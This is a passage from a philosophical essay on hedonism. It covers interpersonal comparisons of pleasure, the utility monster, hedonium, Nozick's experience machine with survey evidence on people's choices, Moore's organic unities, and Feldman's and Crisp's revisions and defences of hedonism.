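We run into similar trouble when we try to judge how happy other people are by imagining ourselves in their place. McGill reports R. M. Hare's view that to tell whether a man is happy, we must imagine having his likes and dislikes as well as his circumstances. If his tastes are the opposite of ours, we may agree that he is satisfied but still be reluctant to call him happy. McGill also discusses a man who spends his evenings stimulating the pleasure centres of his own brain. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart seems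 to deny that this man is really happy, because nobody else would want to change places with him.

But whether Ana would take his place is a poor test of how much pleasure he has. If she imagines taking his place with her own tastes, she will miss the cello. If she imagines having his tastes too, she won't miss anything, but she may still refuse because she doesn't want to become like him. Neither reason for refusing shows that he feels less pleasure than she does.

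### The Brainstorm machine

To check whether a transfer had worked, we would have to compare Ben's experience with Ana's. Dennett imagines a machine, like the one in the film *Brainstorm*, that feeds one person's visual experience into another person's brain. The second person closes his eyes and correctly describes everything the first is looking at, except that he sees a yellow sky and red grass. When a technician turns the plug upside down, the second person sees a blue sky and green grass. The machine can therefore show whether the two people see colours differently only if we know which way round the plug should go. To find that out, the technician has to compare the two people's reports, which were the only evidence anyone had before the machine was built.

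Suppose a similar cable carried pleasure from Ana to Ben and had a volume dial. Ana rates her pleasure at 6. Ben reports 4 with the dial at 1, and 6 with the dial at 1.5. The technician could leave the dial at 1.5 only by assuming that Ben's 6 is the same as Ana's, which is what the machine was meant to test. Brain scans don't avoid this problem, because researchers learn what the patterns mean from people's ratings.

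The technician could set the dial using a hot bath and then test it with coffee, jokes and music. If Ana's and Ben's reports kept agreeing, that would be some evidence that their scales worked the same way. But suppose everything had always felt twice as strong to Ben as to Ana. Where she would rate a feeling 12, he would have learned to rate it 6, so their reports would agree only if the cable doubled her pleasure. A cable that turned her pleasure into displeasure would be easier to detect, because Ben would probably wince and unplug it.

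Ben's choices don't show how his pleasures compare with Ana's, although Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, notes that the difficulty of knowing other people's minds may lead us to hope that their choices will be enough. Suppose Ben is indifferent between an afternoon of gardening and an even chance of a concert or nothing. If nothing is worth 0 to him, gardening and the concert could be worth 3 and 6, or 30 and 60. He would make the same choices in both cases.

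If Ben felt Ana's pleasure for an hour, he could compare it with what he felt while gardening yesterday only by relying on his memory. Dennett thinks this raises the same problem as the cable. He tells a story about two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have both stopped liking the coffee they work on. Chase thinks the coffee tastes the same but he has become more discerning. Sanborn thinks it tastes different and that he would still love the old taste. Each might be wrong, and neither can find out just by tasting the coffee again.

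Tests can help if the change is large. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he tasted a few minutes ago, we shouldn't trust his memory of how coffee tasted six years ago. But his answers depend both on how the coffee tastes to him and on how he judges it, so when the change is small, we can't tell from the tests which of the two has changed.

Chase's wife thinks his story makes no sense: "Once you add the dislike you change the experience!" If she is right, nobody could send Ben the experience of Ana's cello and let him supply his own liking or dislike, because his reaction would change how the cello sounded to him. Dennett also imagines a pill that is supposed to make him like cauliflower without changing its taste. He suspects this is contradictory, but accepts that the taste would still be "sort of" the same, since cauliflower wouldn't start to taste like chocolate cake. So liking something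 may change only part of how it tastes.

Dennett concludes that even perfect technology couldn't compare two people's experiences, and he denies that experiences have the private qualities we would be trying to compare. A hedonist can accept that we couldn't be certain of such comparisons and still think there are facts about them. Two locked safes might contain equal amounts of gold even if nobody could open either. But the council choosing between a concert hall and a swimming pool needs a judgement it can use. It can reasonably assume that people with similar brains, bodies and behaviour feel roughly similar amounts of pleasure. This assumption is much less reliable for a very unusual mind.

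### The utility monster

In 1974, Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a mind that gets enormously more happiness from anything it takes from other people than they lose by giving it up. If we should produce the greatest total happiness, it seems everyone should sacrifice themselves to the monster.

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, replies that this could be true only if the monster's life were worth living millions of times as much as other people's. He says we can't even dimly imagine such a life, so we can't test a moral principle on it. But a smaller monster raises the same problem. Suppose Ben gets three times as much pleasure as Ana from every slice of cake, and never tires of it. To produce the most pleasure, we should give him every slice, including hers. Most of us can imagine that well enough to think it unfair.

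This isn't an objection to hedonism about well-being, which says what is good for each person, not how to share it out. A hedonist could give priority to the people who have least. We also needn't conclude from the monster that amounts of pleasure can't match, since the example only works if we can compare its pleasure with everyone else's. In practice, it would be hard to believe someone who claimed to be a utility monster. Ben could rate his pleasure in the cake at 600, but he might just be using bigger numbers.

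Some accounts of pleasure would limit how strong a pleasure could be. If pleasure is the perfection of an activity, as Strohl reads Aristotle, nothing can be more pleasant than a perfect activity. Moen's idea that each kind of experience has its own range of pleasantness might also set a limit. If pleasure is instead a separate feeling, it has no obvious upper limit.

A limit on how happy one mind can be wouldn't rule out a monster made up of many people. Parfit compares Nozick's monster to an enormous population whose total happiness is greater only because it has so many people. Each of those lives is easy to imagine, so his reply to Nozick, that we can't imagine the monster's life, doesn't apply to them.

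### Hedonium

Hedonium takes this idea further by removing the people. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in 2012, and it means an arrangement of the universe's resources best suited to producing pleasant experience. He called the equivalent for pain "dolorium". LessWrong, an online forum, describes hedonium as a uniform substance with limited consciousness in constant, supreme bliss. Some people think filling the universe with it would be good, while others think it would be so bad that happiness can't be all that matters.

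Even very mild hedonium would soon produce a lot of pleasure. If 10,000 grains of it each felt only the oyster's 0.1, together they would produce 1,000 point-years every year and pass Haydn's lifetime total of 462 in less than six months. But whether hedonium could exist depends on what pleasure is.

| Account | What hedonium would need | Whether it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| A separate feeling | Only the feeling | Yes, if matter can produce it alone |
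| A dimension of experience (Moen) | Some experience, perhaps just warmth | Yes, but not as pleasure with no other qualities |
| Satisfied desire (Heathwood) | A desire and a belief that it is satisfied | Only if each piece can want and believe things |
| Being pleased about a fact (Feldman) | An attitude to some fact | Only if each piece can have such attitudes |
| The perfection of an activity (Aristotle, as Strohl reads him) | Abilities in use on suitable objects | Not as a uniform, inactive substance |
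| A felt evaluation (Helm) | Things that matter to it, and a readiness for hope, fear and disappointment | Not as a substance capable only of bliss |

An attitude theorist might try to make hedonium by copying the state of Ana's brain when she is pleased that the tune has come back. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, doubts that copying descriptions of happy states would create real happiness if the symbols in them referred to nothing. Ana's thought is about a tune she has heard, but the copies have never heard one. If that means they aren't thinking about a tune, they aren't pleased that it has come back. They might still feel just as Ana does, though, and on a feeling view that would be enough for them to have her pleasure.

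Haybron could accept that hedonium is full of pleasure but deny that it is happy, because a state that stayed the same whatever happened couldn't sum up how things were going for it.

Even if hedonium can feel pleasure, it may be unclear how much pleasure there is. We can count Ana and Ben as two subjects, but a uniform block has no obvious boundaries between one subject and the next. Suppose a litre of hedonium feels bliss, and each half would feel the same bliss by itself. Before we cut it, there might be one pleasure, or two, or three if the whole and both halves each have their own. If each pleasure has an intensity of 10, the total could be 10, 20 or 30. A hedonist would have to say what counts as one subject before adding up the pleasure.

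## Experience machines and the value of pleasure without its usual object

If pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself for a person, it shouldn't matter to her where it comes from. Philosophers have tested this idea with imaginary devices, and they often treat three very different ones as the same.

In *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1961), J. J. C. Smart imagined a bald man of the future with several electrodes in his skull that supply pleasure and little else, one for the pleasure of sex, one for eating, one for drinking, and so on. Although Smart was a utilitarian, he didn't want to say that all our moral planning should lead to this.

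It isn't clear that the man in Smart's example has pleasure without an object. If the eating electrode makes him taste roast beef, it gives him an object as well as pleasure. If he tastes nothing, it is hard to see what makes his pleasure the pleasure of eating rather than of drinking, and one electrode would work as well as several.

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined scientists stimulating a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she is floating in a tank. She picks her experiences for the next two years from a library, and once inside she doesn't know she is in a machine.

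A pill could instead leave Ana's life as it is and make her enjoy it more. She would still play a real cello, but her enjoyment would be 8 rather than 6.

| | Electrodes | Nozick's machine | Pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ana seem to herself to be playing? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is she playing? | No | No | Yes |

Only the electrodes are meant to isolate pleasure. Nozick's machine can't give Ana her pleasure in the suite without also giving her the sound of the cello, the feel of the bow and the memory of having heard the tune before. It keeps her pleasure together with the content of her experience and cuts both off from the world. Someone who thinks pleasure and content are inseparable can therefore agree that the machine would work. If people refuse to use it, their refusal may be evidence of what they think is valuable, but it isn't evidence that pleasure can't exist without content.

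Aristotle's account of pleasure gives better reason than the others to think the machine would fail. If Ana's pleasure is the perfection of her playing, she can't have it in a tank, because she isn't playing anything there.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. They may also want contact with something deeper than a world other people have designed. He then imagined a machine that would make a person brave, and another that would produce in the world whatever she would have achieved. He still found these disturbing, because they would live people's lives for them.

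In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick added the example of a man whose children secretly detest him and whose friends only pretend to admire his art. He takes pleasure in their love and admiration because he believes they are real, but he wants to be loved, not merely to think he is. His pleasure resembles Chloe's at the hanging of the man she believed had killed her brother. An experience machine can produce the belief that such a pleasure depends on, but not the fact that the person cares about.

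### What people say they would choose

Nozick thought people would refuse his machine, and most do when asked. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84 percent) preferred reality.

But many of their reasons had little to do with the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, or said that coming out every two years would be depressing. Philosophers may be no better at accepting the story as given. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality made such mistakes, compared with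 39 percent of the non-philosophers who chose it.

People also tend to prefer whatever they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. To test for this, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked 72 students, in three groups of 24, to imagine they were already in an experience machine and say whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent of those told nothing about their real lives wanted to leave. Only 13 percent did when told that their real life was in a maximum security prison, and 50 percent when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is an illusion. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still defends this explanation and adds that people may be avoiding risk.

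The prison result has little bearing on Nozick's argument, because someone can value reality and still prefer an illusion to prison, and Nozick explicitly set aside comparisons with terrible lives. The Monaco result is more of a problem for him, since that life was both real and pleasant. But with only 24 people, the share in a larger sample could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. Participants might also have thought that leaving the machine meant losing everyone they knew.

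Survey evidence suggests that much of what people want from reality may be the company of particular people. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 Americans whether accepting a permanent place in an experience machine would be best for them, and 42 percent said yes. In another group of 101, who were told that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, 68 percent said yes.

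In the earlier study, Weijers had tried to remove the biases one at a time. Only 16 percent of students chose the machine in Nozick's version. Rewriting the story to remove distractions raised this by 16 points, and asking about a stranger called Boris instead of the student's own life raised it by another 12. In the final version, Boris had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, and had enjoyed himself far more there than in reality. This time, 55 percent said he should choose the machine.

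Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that this doesn't make the majority hedonists. They may think that reality is good for Boris but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Suppose they give his real life 3 points for pleasure and 2 for being real, and his life in the machine 8 for pleasure. They will choose the machine by 8 to 5, even though they don't think only pleasure counts.

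Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that only 29 percent of their participants would use an experience machine, but 53 percent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89 percent would take one that improved their general functioning. Pills are more familiar than experience machines, which probably explains some of the difference. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the experience pill also raises a different question, because people who take it stay in touch with the world. They risk losing the match between how they feel and what is happening to them.

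So the 47 percent who declined the experience pill had reasons beyond preferring reality to illusion. Some may have wanted feelings that suited their lives, while others may dislike drugs. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, suggests a better test, in which people choose between two lives in a machine with the same events. In one, they would feel as good as the events warranted, and in the other, they would feel better. Since both lives are unreal, a preference for reality couldn't explain choosing the first.

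Kelly Inglis (2021) surveyed people about a case closer to Smart's electrodes, in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant bliss, like that of heroin, but no experience of a world. Only 5.3 percent of her participants, at a Chinese university, thought this was a good future to aim for. But she asked about everyone's future, so they may have been making a moral judgement rather than judging how good such a life would be for the person living it.

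### Two lives that feel the same

In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) compares two lives instead of asking what anyone would choose. Adam has a good life of the kind many people in Western countries have. Bill has exactly the same experiences in a machine that a robot connected him to at birth, and nobody knows he exists. Lin thinks Adam's life is better for Adam than Bill's is for Bill. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good, so if Lin is right, hedonism is false. He regards this as some reason to reject hedonism, but not a decisive refutation.

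Status quo bias isn't a problem here, because neither man changes his life. The example also separates the value of a pleasure from its nature more cleanly than Nozick's does. Adam's and Bill's pleasures are equally strong and come with the same content. If Adam's are worth more, the difference must come from something outside his experience.

In a similar comparison, Rowland changed the story of Boris so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. Of the 81 people tested, 73 said he should choose reality.

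Weijers and Nicholls (2018) object to comparisons between equally pleasant real and simulated lives because reality is a "freebie" in them, since nobody has to give up any pleasure to get it. Suppose a woman is advising Boris on which of two such lives to choose. She is 95 percent sure that only experience matters, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that being real would make his life 20 points better. Choosing the real life then gives him an expected gain of 1 point without any loss of pleasure, so she should recommend it even though she is almost certain that hedonism is true. Weijers and Nicholls conclude that a good test must make people trade pleasure against reality, as Nozick's original case did.

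This is a strong objection to Rowland's survey, which asked what Boris should choose. The survey also didn't let people answer that it made no difference, though only one of the 73 indicated that they would have. The objection is weaker against Lin, who asks which life *is* better. Someone may accept a free raffle ticket while thinking it will lose, and she might likewise choose Adam's life just to be safe while thinking it no better than Bill's. If Adam's life still seems better to her after she has noticed this, caution isn't the explanation.

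Shelly Kagan had earlier described a man who dies content, unaware that his wife was unfaithful and his business partner was stealing from him. Many people think his life went badly. Kagan suggested that a person's life might go worse without the person being any worse off. A hedonist could say the same about Bill, though it is hard to know what it means for a life to go badly if it isn't bad for the person who lives it.

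### Molluscs, sadists and wholes

The idea that pleasure needs something else to make it worth having goes back at least to Plato. In the *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would be satisfied with a life of the greatest pleasures but no memory, knowledge or true belief. Protarchus wouldn't remember past pleasures, couldn't look forward to future ones, and wouldn't even realise he was enjoying himself now. Socrates says this would be the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus is lost for words.

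A mollusc couldn't enjoy the return of a tune, because it wouldn't remember having heard it. Someone who refuses a mollusc's life may do so because of the pleasures she would miss, so she could still be a hedonist. Socrates tries to rule this out by saying the life contains the greatest pleasures. But if the greatest pleasures need memory, he is describing something impossible. He also rejects a life of knowledge without any pleasure, and concludes that the best life contains both.

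In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. For example, a pleasure might be worth 1 point by itself, and seeing a beautiful painting without feeling anything might also be worth 1, while enjoying the painting might be worth 10. Moore thought that a part has the same value wherever it occurs, so the other 8 points belong to the whole and not to the pleasure.

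If Moore is right, the value of enjoying something can depend on what is enjoyed, even if pleasure is fully separable from its object. Ben could have exactly Ana's pleasure while filling in his tax form, and the pleasure by itself would be worth 1 point in both cases. But enjoying the suite would be worth far more than enjoying the form.

Moore judged what something was worth in itself by asking how good it would be if it existed quite alone. This test is awkward if pleasantness is a dimension of experience, because it is then like asking how annoying loudness would be without any sound. We can instead compare two experiences that differ only in how pleasant they are. This requires making an experience more pleasant, at least in imagination, but not separating the pleasantness from the experience.

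Moore also thought that some wholes are much worse than their parts, and he counted the enjoyment of cruelty among the great evils. Smart disagreed. He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other people are being tortured and is delighted. Smart thought this better than a universe in which the man has the same belief but is miserable, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to hurt.

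Many people will still find the sadist's delight repulsive. But his delight might make him a worse person without making him worse off. People who resent a bully for enjoying himself seem to assume that he is getting something good that he doesn't deserve. A hedonist about well-being can agree with them, because she claims only that the bully's pleasure is good *for him*. If Brentano meant that pleasure in the bad is also bad for the person who feels it, he needs a further argument against the hedonist.

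### Feelings that suit their objects

In *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, Kahane (2011) argues that people have two kinds of reasons concerning their feelings. Hedonic reasons are reasons to make oneself feel good and avoid feeling bad. Affective reasons are reasons to have feelings that fit their objects, as joy fits good news, even if those feelings have no useful effects. For example, a dying woman may have reason to feel satisfied with her life, though the feeling can't change what she does with it.

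The two kinds of reasons conflict when somebody dies. Grief hurts, so a widow has a hedonic reason to avoid it, but her loss is an affective reason to grieve. Kahane thinks that affective reasons usually win, since few people would think it right for her to prevent her grief with a nice holiday. He allows exceptions, since we try to comfort people whose grief is excessive and may keep bad news from someone already very unhappy.

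Kahane exempts physical pleasures, because nobody can sensibly criticise a man for not enjoying his meal. Ana's pleasure in the suite is harder to classify. We can sensibly say that a beautiful passage deserves to be enjoyed, but not that it deserves exactly a 6. If several levels of pleasure are fitting, a pill could raise hers to 8 without making it unfitting. That would not hold if she had just heard that her sister was ill.

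Kahane also considers an objection to taking pills to feel good that applies even when a person has every reason to be happy. Her feeling would match her reasons, but she wouldn't be responding to them. He compares this with taking a pill to believe in evolution. The belief would be true, but the person wouldn't hold it because of the evidence. Kahane replies that this may still be better than not believing it. Likewise, someone who can't feel joy at good news may be better off feeling it with a pill's help than not at all.

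A pill also needn't stop Ana from responding to the music, just as a person wearing reading glasses is still responding to the words on the page. Kahane's objection would apply to a pill that raised only the constant in Rutledge's equation, since Ana would feel better however she played. But if she had been numb with exhaustion, a pill that strengthened her responses to good and bad playing might make her feelings more fitting. Kahane accepts that pills could corrupt people's emotional lives, but he doesn't think this is a persuasive objection to them, partly because our emotions often fail to match our reasons already.

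An unfitting feeling might still be good for the person who has it, because whether a feeling fits is a different question from whether it is good to have. A very funny joke deserves amusement, but it would be better not to be amused by it at a funeral. Conversely, unfounded joy might do a person good even though nothing deserves it. Kahane leaves open whether responding to affective reasons makes people better off.

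Nozick ended his later discussion with a similar idea, that people want to be happy but also want their lives and characters to merit it. Both the tank and the pill can make a person happy, but the pill leaves that person free to have a life that merits happiness.

### A pill for the joy of discovery

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take one. Stock replied that taking them would be much more fun than doing the science, and Yudkowsky said that was why he would make sure not to take them.

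If such a pill makes a chemist believe that she has discovered something, it is a small experience machine. If it doesn't, she may feel elated without thinking she has discovered anything. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that this would work, because the chemist's mind would keep searching for her achievement and finding nothing. The joy might survive as a general good mood, but it would be odd to call that the joy of discovery.

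Yudkowsky's argument applies however the pill works. He accepts that happiness matters and plays a part in most decisions, but it could be the only thing of value only if nothing else ever counted in favour of a choice. If he takes ibuprofen while writing, he wants to relieve his headache, but he also wants to finish the piece. He thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it. He wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screen in a closed room if nobody ever saw them.

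This resembles Moore's view that a whole can be worth more than its parts. But Yudkowsky is mostly describing what he cares about for the future, which may differ from what is good for him. Someone might give up an easier and happier life to make a real discovery, and think the sacrifice worthwhile *because* it was a sacrifice. A hedonist about well-being can admire her for it and still say the pill would have been better for her.

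### Counting some pleasures for less

Feldman accepts that Bill's pleasures are worth less than Adam's and changes hedonism to allow for it. On one version of his theory, a pleasure counts for more if what the person is pleased about is true. Suppose a pleasure in something false counts for a tenth as much. An hour of pleasure at 6 from really playing the suite is then worth 6 points, while an hour at 10 from seeming to play it in a tank is worth 1. The pleasure in the tank would have to be at 60 to be worth as much.

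But some of what Ana is pleased about in the tank is true. She really is having the sensation of a low, warm note, so Feldman's theory would discount her pleasure in playing well but not her pleasure in the sound. It would also count the pleasure of a hot bath in full, even if there were no water. That seems right, since most people object less to a simulated bath than to a simulated marriage.

Another version adjusts the value of a pleasure for whether its object deserves to be enjoyed. Feldman's example is Porky, who spends his life enjoying obscene activities in a pigsty. Porky may have a great deal of pleasure, but it adds little to the value of his life if none of its objects deserve to be enjoyed. This version can discount the sadist's pleasure too.

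Lin notes that some philosophers doubt whether these theories are really hedonism. In the theories' defence, truth and desert only multiply the value of pleasure. Someone who knows a great many truths but enjoys none of them gains nothing, because there is no pleasure to multiply. If knowledge counted as a separate good, it would still benefit him. But on these theories, two people with equal pleasure can have lives of unequal value solely because their pleasures have different objects, which Bentham would have seen as giving up his main point.

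### Explaining the reluctance away

Crisp defends a simpler hedonism. He compares two lives that feel exactly the same, one spent writing a great novel and making scientific discoveries and the other spent in an experience machine. He admits that most people will recoil from the claim that these lives are equally good, but he thinks we should ask where this reaction comes from. People who cared about achieving things, and not just about feeling that they had, probably did better at finding food and raising children. We may have inherited their concern for real achievement even if only enjoyment is good for us.

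Crisp adds that people who pursue only enjoyment tend to get less of it. Ana enjoys the suite as much as she does because she wants to play it well. If she had cared only about enjoying herself, she might have given up after a month. Rawlette (2010) argues that hedonism itself may therefore justify treating other things as good in themselves. If so, we would expect people to be reluctant to enter the machine even if hedonism were true.

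This explanation weakens the evidence against hedonism, but it could also weaken the evidence for it, because our ancestors' liking for pleasure and dislike of pain helped them survive. Lin makes a similar point about a psychological version of the argument, on which people come to want other things only because those things have brought them pleasure. He says that even if this were true, it wouldn't support the claim that pleasure is the only basic good. A hedonist could reply that we don't have to rely on inherited opinions about pleasure, because we can tell that it is good by feeling it. But even if Ana can tell that a pleasure is good by feeling it, she can't tell in the same way that nothing else is good.
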